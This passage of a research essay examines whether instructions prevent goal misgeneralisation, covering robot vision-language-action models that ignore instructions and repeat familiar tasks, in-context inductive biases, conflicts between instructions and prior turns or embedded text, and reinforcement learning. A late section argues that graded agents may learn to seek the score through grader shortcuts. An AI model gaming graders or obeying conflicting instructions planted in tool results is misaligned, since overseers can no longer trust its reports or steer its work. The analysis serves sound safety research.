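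Adding red lines and yellow gems to the training would have been enough to teach one goal without any words, but the words can be reused for other goals. Ten colours and 40 shapes make 400 kinds of object. If each shape word occurs with two colours, and the designer spreads the colours evenly, 80 phrases are enough to settle the meaning of all 50 words, and the other 320 combinations need no training of their own. For example, an agent could learn "line" from blue and green lines and then receive it as an instruction in mazes where every line is yellow.

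This saving depends on the agent combining the meanings of separate words. If it learned "red line" and "yellow gem" as single labels, "red gem" would be as new to it as "dax". So the result still depends on an inductive bias, but now one about how the agent puts phrases together. Testing the agent on phrases left out of training would show whether it has the right bias.

### Why a policy may ignore an instruction it could have learned

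The argument so far assumes that the agent pays attention to the words. In the original mazes it would have no reason to, because each maze contained only one object. Even if the designer varied the objects and always named the right one, the agent could earn full reward by going to whatever object was there. Hill and colleagues avoided this problem by putting two objects in each room, so that the correct choice depended on the word.

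Putting two objects in a scene is not enough to teach an agent to follow instructions if something else in the scene also indicates which one to pick. For example, a robot might train at two tables, A and B, that each hold a can of soup and a bottle of sauce in a different arrangement. The instruction is always "pick up the soup" at table A and "pick up the sauce" at table B. The robot can then succeed in training either by following the instruction or by ignoring it and choosing the object based on the table.

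| Situation | Policy that depends on the table | Policy that depends on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Table A, "soup" (training) | Soup | Soup |
| Table B, "sauce" (training) | Sauce | Sauce |
| Table A, "sauce" (test) | Soup | Sauce |
| Table B, "soup" (test) | Sauce | Soup |

The instruction has become one more feature that always occurs together with others. *LangForce* (2026) expresses this with conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the scene is known:

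$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

Here $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once you have seen the scene. Watching the robot act can't remove more uncertainty than that. When each table has only one task, no uncertainty remains, so the left-hand side is also zero.

*LangForce* slightly overstates its result when it concludes that the model can't learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already conveys. The inequality describes the training data, in which the instruction adds no information, but a policy that depends on the instruction has the same training error as one that depends on the table. Inductive bias therefore decides between them, as it did between colour and shape.

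Mixing the pairs changes this only gradually. If a fraction $q$ of the episodes at each table use the other instruction, a policy that ignores language succeeds in $1-q$ of all episodes there. At $q$ = 2% it still succeeds 98% of the time, and the instruction carries only 0.14 bits of information that the scene does not. At 10% the figures are 90% and 0.47 bits. The scene stops helping only when $q$ reaches 50%, where the instruction supplies the full bit. A training process that underweights evidence might well produce the policy that ignores language when that policy succeeds 98% of the time.

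### Robots that received a different instruction

Robotics has many cases of this kind. Developers build a *vision-language-action model* by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out tasks, each paired with an instruction. The robot learns by imitation, usually without any reward, but demonstrations can leave the goal open just as rewards can. Because words like "soup" and "sauce" appear many times in the model's earlier training, its failures are more likely to come from not acting on an instruction than from not understanding it.

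In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran a close version of the two-table example on a real robot. They trained π0, a widely used model, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. They also describe three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

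Most of the other tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Developers commonly train and evaluate on the same LIBERO tasks, with small changes in where the objects start. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements. It did so again when they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, and when they removed the dressing, leaving nothing to grasp. Success rates that were above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0% under some of the changes.

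Grasping at empty air is a failure of capability, though, since it serves no goal. Scenes in which both the old task and the new one are possible give better evidence of goal misgeneralisation, because the robot can show competence at the wrong task. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) told robots to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always called for the alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

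This also changed how the researchers understood an earlier, more favourable result. When they reworded the instructions, the model OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 81.5% of the time, down from 97.1%. It might have understood the new wording, or it might have barely used the text. Testing the model with a blank instruction helps distinguish these explanations, and on one group of tasks its success rate stayed largely unchanged.

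Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, give figures for blank instructions in each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Task group | OpenVLA-OFT, with / without instruction | π0, with / without | π0.5, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% / 83.2% | 96.8% / 28.0% | 98.8% / 68.2% |
| Object | 98.4% / 98.2% | 98.8% / 26.8% | 98.2% / 56.6% |
| Goal | 97.9% / 10.0% | 95.8% / 3.4% | 98.0% / 10.2% |
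| Long | 94.5% / 85.0% | 85.2% / 15.6% | 92.4% / 71.6% |

The Goal tasks all take place in one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task, and every model fails without it. In the Object tasks, each target has its own arrangement of surrounding objects, and OpenVLA-OFT does just as well with no instruction. Fei and colleagues write that this model's performance fell significantly only on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% that Fang and colleagues report for the Goal tasks. The 10% is more plausible, because the robot could not work out the task from the Goal scene alone.

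The models also never saw a blank instruction in training, so a drop in success doesn't prove that a model follows its instructions. To test that directly, Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes. Each task was possible in its scene but rare or absent in the robot's training there. They counted how often the robot completed the instructed task and how often the old one.

| Model | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old task |
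|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robots had therefore kept their skill and were mostly using it on a task nobody had asked for, which meets Starace's definition of goal misgeneralisation. π0 shows why the blank test is not enough. It averaged only 18.5% without an instruction, but when given a new instruction, it still completed the old task more than four times as often as the task it was told to do.

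Fang and colleagues removed the old target from some of the scenes to test whether the robots had failed because they didn't understand the new instructions or couldn't handle the new objects. On average, the robots then touched the instructed object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and completed the task in 40%, up from 20%. It seems the models could often connect the words to the right object but went to the familiar one when it was available. Part of the rise may be luck, since a robot that grabs objects at random is more likely to pick the right one when there are fewer of them.

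### The same model with and without a telling scene

If the training scenes are responsible, a single model should follow instructions in some scenes and ignore them in others. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested this with OpenVLA-OFT in 21,350 episodes. Xie and Alanwar kept the starting position fixed and replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene.

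The model completed the new task in 97% of trials on the Goal tasks but in only 0 to 1% on the Object tasks, where it completed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100% of trials. Training a separate policy for each group does not explain the difference, because a single policy trained on all four groups of tasks completed the new task in 98% and 0% of trials, respectively. Whether this model follows instructions therefore depends on which tasks it is tested on.

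π0.5 behaved differently. It matched OpenVLA-OFT's 97% on the Goal tasks, but on the Object tasks it completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. So a model can learn to use an instruction that its training scenes made redundant, which the strict reading of the *LangForce* inequality would not allow. But the instruction and the layout then compete, and in two fifths of the trials the robot achieved neither goal. A designer might prefer this to confident pursuit of the wrong task, although a robot that stops halfway can cause problems of its own.

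Xie and Alanwar also tried to produce the effect deliberately. They trained the base OpenVLA model on the Goal tasks with a coloured square painted in the corner of every image, one colour for each of the ten tasks, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. The model still relied on the instruction, which suggests that redundancy alone was not enough to make it stop using the words. When the square and the instruction disagreed, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task matching the square only 7 to 8% of the time.

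Their explanation is that the base model could already use instructions, so the error was gone before the model could learn much about the square. Brown and Young found something similar in their mazes, where an agent that could already find red crosses by looking for red learned less about crosses. On this account, agents tend to rely on the feature they can use first, which in the Object tasks was the layout.

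This is encouraging for telling an agent its goal, because the model followed the words over a simple colour cue that fitted the training just as well. But the experiment used only one training run per condition, a small square as the cue, and a method that adjusts only a limited part of the network. The model might have relied more on a larger or more natural cue. The attempt to shift the model's reliance also failed, so the link between redundant scenes and ignored instructions remains a correlation across three groups of tasks, as Xie and Alanwar say.

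### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the scene doesn't predict the instruction. Xing and colleagues model a collection as two equally large parts that share no viewpoints and no tasks. They measure the link between viewpoint and task by normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1. Knowing the viewpoint tells you which part of the collection you are in, which is worth exactly 1 bit. If $C$ is the sum of the entropies of viewpoints and tasks within the two parts, the measure works out as

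$$\bar I = \frac{2 \times 1}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

With one viewpoint and one task in each part, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely tasks in each part, $C$ is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

Variety within each part is not a complete solution, although the formula makes it look like one, because the viewpoint still carries 1 bit of information about the task. With variety, the robot has to use the instruction for the other 2 bits, which select among the four tasks it knows from that viewpoint, but it might still never attempt the other four from there. Only overlap between the parts removes this last shortcut, and Xing and colleagues recommend both overlap and variety. Where new data are too expensive, they report that altering existing recordings to increase variety and reduce the differences between the parts also made π0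 less dependent on such shortcuts.

Another weakness in the data is its repetitive instructions. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. A model trained repeatedly on the same few sentences can treat each as a code for a familiar movement.

Fang and colleagues leave the training alone and strengthen the instruction's effect while the robot is acting. They compute one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerate the difference:

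$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose the familiar soup is at position 0, the sauce is at position 10, and the instruction "pick up the sauce" moves the robot's aim from 0 to 4. Setting $\omega$ to 2 moves the aim to 8, which may be close enough, while setting $\omega$ to 3 overshoots to 12. But if the instruction doesn't change the aim at all, the difference that $\omega$ multiplies is zero, and no value of $\omega$ will help.

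The results are roughly what this would suggest. The simplest version, which blanks the instruction to get $a_{\text{without}}$, raised π0.5's success rate on the instructed task from 13.2% to 16.8%. Using a separately trained model without language input raised it to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT, which had hardly used the instructions, improved from 0.4% to 0.9% with the first method and 2.1% with the second. Even with the separate model, π0.5 completed the old task more often (36.2%) than the instructed one. The gains were larger on a real robot, where task success rose by 17.2 percentage points on average.

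Other proposals change how the model learns. *LangForce* rewards a policy for actions that depend on the part of the instruction that can't be predicted from the scene. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) splits the policy into a large component that links vision to action and a small one that uses the instruction to choose among the actions. Neither change can add evidence to a data set with only one task per scene, where the correct action never depends on the instruction. But both can make training more likely to produce a policy that uses the instruction, by replacing one inductive bias with another that suits the designer better.

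To show whether language guides the robot, a test of such remedies should measure how often it obeys a clear instruction that conflicts with the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 then averaged 26.25% on LIBERO, and one of the proposed methods raised this to 62.50%, including 96.2% on the Object tasks. That is useful for keeping a robot working when an instruction arrives garbled. But "do something" doesn't mention the salad dressing, so a robot that still fetches it must have got the task from the scene. A policy that ignored language could score perfectly on the Object tasks. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that two ways of varying the wording led to different conclusions about the same models, and warns that any single score for "language robustness" would depend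 heavily on how the testers changed the instructions.

### Direct tests of language against goal misgeneralisation

Starace's 2023 thesis is one of the few attempts to test directly whether an instruction prevents goal misgeneralisation. According to its Ecosyste.ms listing, the code uses a modified version of BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent carries out short English instructions. The demonstration videos show agents responding to "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb". The listing gives no success rates, and a video of an agent at the right object can't show whether the instruction prevented misgeneralisation. A useful test would compare how agents trained with and without instructions behave in scenes where features that appeared together in training no longer do.

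In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one over another. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment act as a second, unintended goal input. The layouts in LIBERO's Object tasks seem to work in much the same way. The designers supplied a sentence to tell the robot what to fetch, but OpenVLA-OFT used the arrangement of the groceries instead.

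## Whether a prompt changes which feature a pretrained model uses

The robots that fetched the wrong groceries had learnt in scenes where they could succeed without using their instructions. A language agent like those Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe isn't trained on its own task. Its designer takes a finished language model and changes only the *prompt*, the text and sometimes images that the model receives. The weights stay fixed, so the model can't learn from the task to ignore its instruction. Whether it understands and follows the instruction depends on its earlier training and the rest of the prompt.

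### What pretraining adds

In *pretraining*, developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. That text mentions colours and shapes in the varied combinations that the maze lacked, and some sentences contrast the two, such as "follow the red line, not the yellow one". A model that treated "line" and "yellow" as synonyms would predict that sentence badly, so training teaches it to distinguish them.

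However, pretraining separates only features that vary independently in the text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* finds that models learn to associate a subject area with the sentence structures common in it, and that this association can override a prompt's meaning. Colour and shape words are much easier to separate, but a less familiar pair of features might not be.

There is evidence that a prompt can strengthen the relevant feature inside a model. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, represents the same object under a prompt about shape and a prompt about colour. At each layer, the researchers measured how much more strongly the model represented the object's true shape under the shape prompt than under the colour prompt. They made the matching comparison for its true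 colour. The shape prompt strengthened the representation of the object's true shape and weakened that of its true colour. It also weakened shapes that were not in the image, so it did not simply strengthen everything to do with shape. The effect was larger for shape than for colour. These results do not guarantee that the model's answer follows the strengthened feature, which behavioural tests would have to check.

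### The default when examples are ambiguous

A language model can also pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. These examples can be as ambiguous as the maze rewards. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested whether models generalise by colour or shape from such examples. It found a moderate average preference for shape, whereas the original maze agent preferred colour. The preference for shape was stronger when the examples were images. With text, word order mattered, so a model might generalise differently from "yellow, diagonal" and "diagonal, yellow". The researchers suggest that the models may be sensibly inferring which feature matters more, since speakers tend to mention the more important one first.

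*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard design for such tests. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3 models. In one of its prompts, the reviews labelled 1 were all positive and about films, and those labelled 0 were all negative and about restaurants, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight per label. The researchers tested the model on 1,200 cases where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answer matched each feature.

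They compared davinci, which had only been pretrained, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Both models nearly always used sentiment rather than features such as length or punctuation. On questions about the relation between two sentences, davinci tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning. When the task was to recognise toxic comments, neither model clearly used one feature more than another.

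### How far an instruction moved the default

Si and colleagues next put an instruction before the examples, such as one to predict whether a review ends with an exclamation mark or a full stop. In a separate condition, they replaced the labels 1 and 0 with meaningful words. The table gives results for text-davinci-002 on features it did not usually use for the task. The fourth column gives the instruction's effect as a change in the odds, calculated from the two percentages before it.

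| Feature the designer wants (usual task) | No instruction | Instruction | Odds multiplied by | Meaningful labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review (sentiment) | 7.6% | 98.9% | 1,100 | 99.5% |
| Religion mentioned (toxicity) | 58.0% | 90.6% | 7 | 92.3% |
| Genre of the text (entailment) | 34.1% | 75.8% | 6 | 96.6% |
| Words in capitals (sentiment) | 1.6% | 38.3% | 38 | 12.8% |
| Final punctuation (sentiment) | 0.9% | about 15% | 19 | 3.4% |
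| Shared words (entailment) | 39.2% | 35.4% | 0.9 | 36.1% |
| Question word (question answering) | 20.3% | 16.5% | 0.8 | 99.9% |

In the top two rows, the instruction largely determines which feature the model uses. In the next three it shifts the model's preference but doesn't fully determine it, and in the last two it has no useful effect. A designer could therefore conclude that telling the model which feature to use is enough after testing only the film and restaurant reviews, or that it is pointless after testing only question words.

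Si and colleagues conclude that their interventions work less well against a strong bias. That is true of the model's final behaviour, but the changes in odds show a slightly different pattern. The instruction about capitals multiplied the odds by 38 and the one about genre by only six, yet the model followed genre twice as often because it was already much more likely to do so without an instruction. The instruction about capitals had a large effect, but not large enough to overcome the model's default. These multipliers are rough because the percentages in the "No instruction" column are small, but the imprecision is not enough to reverse the comparison.

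Strength of bias doesn't explain the bottom two rows, where the model was less biased against the designer's feature than against capitals. For shared words, Si and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble recognising the feature. That can't be the reason for question words, because labelling the answers "be" and "do" raised the figure to 99.9%. The instruction was also clear enough. The model had to answer 1 or 0 depending on whether the question word was "is/was" or "do/does/did". This looks like a failure of guidance, in which the model can detect the feature and has been told to use it but answers the question in the passage anyway.

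Meaningful labels convey the task, but they also make the rival answer awkward to give, which may explain some of their success. "Be" and "do" are poor ways of saying yes and no, while 1 and 0 suit both tasks equally well. In a maze, naming the line would not have this effect, because the gem would stay just as easy to reach.

Wording also accounts for some of the weak results. The instruction about review length asks the model to predict whether a review is *longer* than 40 words, then says to answer 1 if it is *shorter*. The model complied in only 18.9% of cases, and I would not attribute all of that to the model. Every test offered only two answers, so a figure near 50% could mean either that the model split evenly between two features or that it was guessing.

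Instruction tuning made a large difference. Averaged over the features that were not the usual basis for the task, instructions raised text-davinci-002's use of the intended feature by 24.2 percentage points but lowered davinci's by 2.4. When davinci was told to separate film reviews from restaurant reviews, it did so in 22.4% of cases, compared with 43.9% without the instruction. Meaningful labels raised this to 99.0%. So davinci could use the feature, and its training text surely contained the vocabulary for it, but pretraining had not made it treat a sentence at the top of the prompt as an instruction.

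Examples could fail as badly as instructions. In another condition, Si and colleagues changed half of the 16 examples so that only the intended feature predicted the label. An ideal reasoner would need just one of these, but with eight, text-davinci-002 followed punctuation in only 2.0% of cases, up from 0.9%. A model can evidently underweight evidence within a single prompt, as the trained policies did.

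### Ambiguous instructions and ambiguous examples

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) varied how much the instruction revealed and compared language models with people. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, uses sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. The task is to label each sentence X or Y according to one of these two features. The model saw one labelled sentence with both features and one with neither, and then had to label a sentence with only one of them. The instruction either named the relevant feature ("contains a reference to an animal") or replaced it with "[category withheld]".

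When the prompt didn't name the category, people and the better models scored about 50%, as they should. When it did, people got perfect scores on five of the six tasks, and the instruction-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The other models did poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci and the smaller instruction-trained models, so a model needed both size and training on human feedback to use the instruction reliably.

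These tasks made it about as easy as possible for an instruction to work. The sentences were short, the features concerned meaning, and the examples fit the instruction, though they fit the alternative equally well. The human figures come from only 33 people, five or six per task, who each answered a single prompt.

People's own biases can fill in what an instruction leaves out. When the relevant feature was negation ("may not be in the film studio"), people scored 100% even though the instruction didn't mention it. About eight or nine people faced that task, so guessing would produce a perfect score less than once in 250 attempts. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people but not to models. A person writing an instruction might then leave out something that seems too obvious to mention, and the model would have no indication that it mattered.

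Tamkin and colleagues also withheld the category, so the relevant feature had to be inferred from the examples alone. Once the first example has fixed which answer goes with which value, each further example has an even chance of separating the two features. The task therefore remains ambiguous after $n$ examples with probability $2^{-(n-1)}$, which is 1 in 16 after five, and the researchers gave 20. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants, who may have been getting tired, but every model fell well short of an ideal learner.

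Fine-tuning davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks brought it level with text-davinci-002 on the other two. The same amount of training on unambiguous prompts didn't help. So training can teach a model to use disambiguating evidence, but ordinary practice at the task may not.

In a more practical case, where such an ambiguity could easily go unnoticed, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named users. Both examples in the prompt had Japanese names and a server region in Japan. For a new user, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another, and it switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin nearly eliminated the problem. An instruction to use the same region for everyone might also have worked, but the person writing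 the prompt would have had to anticipate the ambiguity.

### Shape and texture in images

In all these tests the features were already in words. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested whether an instruction can change which feature a model uses in an image. They used *cue-conflict* images, which an algorithm makes by giving the object in one photograph the surface texture of another. A picture might have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The model chooses from 16 categories, and its *shape bias* is the share of its shape or texture answers that follow the shape:

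$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People score 96% on this measure, while ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scores 22%. Most of the vision-language models scored between 53% and 74% when Gavrikov and colleagues asked them which option best described the image. GPT-4V scored 47.9%, though it refused to answer about a tenth of the questions.

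The researchers then replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture". Asking for the shape often made little difference, while asking for the texture had a larger effect. Synonyms for the two words had similar effects, which suggests that the models were responding to meaning rather than to specific words. To find better prompts, they also had a language model repeatedly write new ones and told it how each had scored.

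The largest reported range was for InternVL-Chat 1.1. Its default shape bias was 68.3%, and prompts raised it by about 4 percentage points, to 72%, or lowered it by about 19, to 49%, a total range of 23.3 points. Even with the most effective texture prompt, the model followed shape in almost half of its recognisable answers, so prompting shifted the bias but did not fully control it. Accuracy barely changed, which means the model was replacing one kind of answer with the other.

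The range between those extremes could be too wide or too narrow. The search for prompts used the same images as the final measurement, which inflates the result. But the researchers consider the range a lower bound because a better search might find stronger prompts. The handwritten instruction was also odd, because it asked for a texture and then offered answers such as "airplane" and "bear". A sentence explaining that the surface came from a different object might have worked better.

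The three models whose confidence Gavrikov and colleagues could examine put nearly all of it on a single answer, and the answer matching the conflicting cue usually did not rank second. A model with a shape bias of 49% was therefore confident about nearly every picture, rather than undecided about each, and the prompt changed which pictures it classified by shape. An agent built on such a model would show no hesitation when it headed for the wrong object.

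People do not fully follow such instructions either. In an earlier experiment, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%, down from 96%. They presumably understood the request, so a model that only partly complies on these images may have understood it too. The images may be part of the difficulty. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that some of the supposed textures contain recognisable outlines of the object they came from. A model that answers "elephant" may therefore be following a shape, which makes both the default biases and the shifts after prompting less certain.

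Models also have strong defaults when colour competes with a written word. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test, in which the word "red" might appear in blue ink. Across eight models, including CLIP and Qwen2-VL, preferences overwhelmingly followed the word rather than the ink colour. The researchers then altered the models' internal representations instead of using a prompt. Pushing them towards the word reliably flipped the preference, but pushing them towards the ink colour worked less well. In Gavrikov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, preferences moved more easily away from the default, so there seems to be no general rule about which direction is easier.

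### When examples contradict the instruction

An agent's prompt soon fills with a record of its past actions, and that record may conflict with its instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests this conflict with conversations in which the user asks for one kind of behaviour, such as answering in a particular language, but the assistant's earlier turns, all written by the researchers, show another. The researchers tested 13 models with 16 instructions and up to 50 contrary turns. The average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%, depending on the model.

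A long record of contrary behaviour could outweigh a clear instruction. Suppose the instruction makes the requested behaviour 99 times as likely as the alternative, and each earlier turn that goes against it multiplies the odds of the alternative by 1.1. Fifty such turns multiply those odds by $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, which makes the requested behaviour slightly less likely than the alternative. A careful reader would not apply the full factor of 1.1 to every turn, because fifty repetitions of one mistake are not fifty independent pieces of evidence.

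A model may also be right to follow the pattern in some cases. If an assistant has answered in French 50 times and the user hasn't complained, perhaps the user no longer minds. That defence seems reasonable for some of the instructions, but less so for a request to output one specific token, because that request is so explicit.

The conflict can be much shorter than 50 turns. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gives a model an explicit rule about a word, then a single sentence that uses the word. The effect depended on how that usage related to the rule. The later text can change what the model takes the rule to mean, so the model may misunderstand the rule as well as fail to follow it.

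Examples can even replace a familiar meaning. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, addition problems written with "×" instead of "+". The model's answers were very sensitive to the prompt at first, but became less so as more examples, up to 50, established that the task was addition. The sensitivity persisted when the misleading sign varied between examples. A designer can therefore use consistent examples to teach a model an unusual sense of "line", but a consistent run of trips to yellow gems might do the same by accident.

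Whether an agent follows an instruction also depends on the other instructions it reads. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested an instruction from the operator, who configures the agent, against a conflicting one elsewhere in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction, which came first, in 76% to 85% of cases when the two instructions stood alone, and in 46% to 70% when they were embedded in realistic documents, notes and tool results. In these realistic prompts, models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. An agent told "Go to the line" may therefore do so in a short test but follow a conflicting instruction that it reads an hour later.

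### Whether stronger models comply more

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that most of these failures belong to weak or outdated models, and that stronger models comply more. The older evidence supports them. Instructions didn't help davinci but helped text-davinci-002 a good deal, and in AmbiBench only the largest models with feedback training came near human accuracy. Designers today can choose far more capable models, and at least one that Camassa and Shiller tested followed its instructions 99% of the time even when the record contradicted them.

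Newer results support a weaker version of the reply. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives Qwen models of different sizes the same inputs with either a standard instruction or one that conflicts with the usual task. Given the conflicting instruction, small models often did the usual task competently instead. Larger models generally did better with both instructions, though not on every task, and still did clearly worse with the conflicting one. Lim and Lim (2026), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, likewise find that larger models are more accurate overall, but that adherence to simple instructions stays inconsistent across sizes. Gavrikov and colleagues saw no sign that a 34-billion-parameter language model made InternVL easier to steer than a 13-billion-parameter one, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

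The rates in Camassa and Shiller's experiment were largely uncorrelated with standard measures of capability, which is the strongest evidence against the reply. If capability alone produced compliance, the models at 1% should have been the weak ones. The type of training probably matters more, as it did for davinci and text-davinci-002, which differed mainly in their training. Some skills of more capable models could also make matters worse. Si and colleagues cite work in which larger models were better at learning from examples whose labels contradicted their usual meaning. This skill helps when the examples are right, but it would also make a model quicker to adopt a bad pattern from its own history.

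Ordinary tests of instruction following may miss the problem, because most of their instructions are for things the model would readily do. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects requests that go against habits from training, such as answering a question contrary to fact or solving a problem that only resembles a textbook classic. Some of the 15 models it compares rank lower on these requests than on the conventional version of the test. "Reach the line" is a hard instruction only for a model that would otherwise have gone to the gem, so a designer checking whether the instruction works also has to find out what the model does without it.

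## Whether the instruction still governs after further reinforcement learning

The language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described in 2023 had fixed weights, so the same model read the instructions throughout. Developers of leading agents now train the model itself by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, such as searching for information or writing and running code. A grader scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. In its 2026 safety overview for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better behaviour partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning".

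During further reinforcement learning, the instruction is part of the training data. An agent that reads "fix the bug" before thousands of graded attempts can come to respond differently to those words, depending on what the grader accepts. So an agent that understood and followed its instructions before this training may not do so afterwards.

### Following the instruction or seeking the score

Suppose the agent repairs software and the grader runs tests on the repaired program. Two goals fit this training: doing what the instruction says and doing what scores well. As long as good repairs pass the tests and bad ones fail, both goals earn the same reward on every attempt. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, as it was between "yellow" and "line", so further attempts of the same kind don't change the odds.

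The two goals come apart when the grader makes mistakes or the task is impossible.

| Situation | Agent that follows the instruction | Agent that seeks the score | Reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the instructed result passes | Passes if it can do the work | Passes if it can do the work | Neither |
| A shortcut also passes | Passes if it can do the work | Passes | Seeking the score, if the work is hard |
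| The instructed result is impossible, but a shortcut passes | Fails | Passes | Seeking the score |

No row of the table favours following the instruction over seeking the score, so this ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one between colour and shape. A designer who adds a rewarded red line to the mazes gives the agent evidence for "line" and against "yellow". But no graded attempt can count against seeking the score, because the reward is the score. If the designer notices a shortcut and corrects the grader, an agent that seeks the score also drops the shortcut, and training returns to the case in the top row.

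The pressure from the other rows may be small. Suppose the grader accepts a shortcut on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tasks, and an agent that does the work honestly passes a fraction $h$ of those. An agent that always finds the shortcut raises its average score by

$$\varepsilon(1-h).$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 2% and $h$ = 60%, the gain is only 0.8 percentage points. But it never favours following the instruction, and reinforcement learning is designed to find such gains. An agent that guesses wrongly about the grader can lose reward, but this trains it to guess better rather than to follow the instruction.

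On the other hand, an agent often has no better information about the grader than the instruction, so seeking the score mostly means doing as it is told. The model also usually follows instructions before this training starts. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, a robot model that could already use its instructions kept relying on them when a coloured square identified the task equally well. The maze agents also kept goals from an earlier stage of training. A language model might keep its habit of following instructions in the same way. When the grading is right, the outcome again depends on inductive bias, particularly the bias from pretraining and instruction tuning.

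### Changing the instruction during training

There is direct evidence that the instruction in the training prompt affects what a model learns from otherwise identical examples. It comes from *inoculation prompting*, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it later, when nobody asks for it. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

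Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, recreated the ambiguity of the yellow line in a language model. They had one model answer short mathematical problems in Spanish, all in capital letters, so that Spanish and capitals always occurred together, as colour and shape did in the maze. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate these answers. The copies' training differed only in the system prompt, the operator's text at the start of each conversation. One copy was given "You always respond in Spanish", another "You always speak in all-caps", and a third "You are a helpful assistant".

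Finally, they tested the copies with prompts that asked for neither trait. The table gives the share of answers that showed exactly one of the two.

| Training prompt asked for | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters | English in capitals, when told to be concise | Spanish in ordinary letters, when told to be concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
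| Capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

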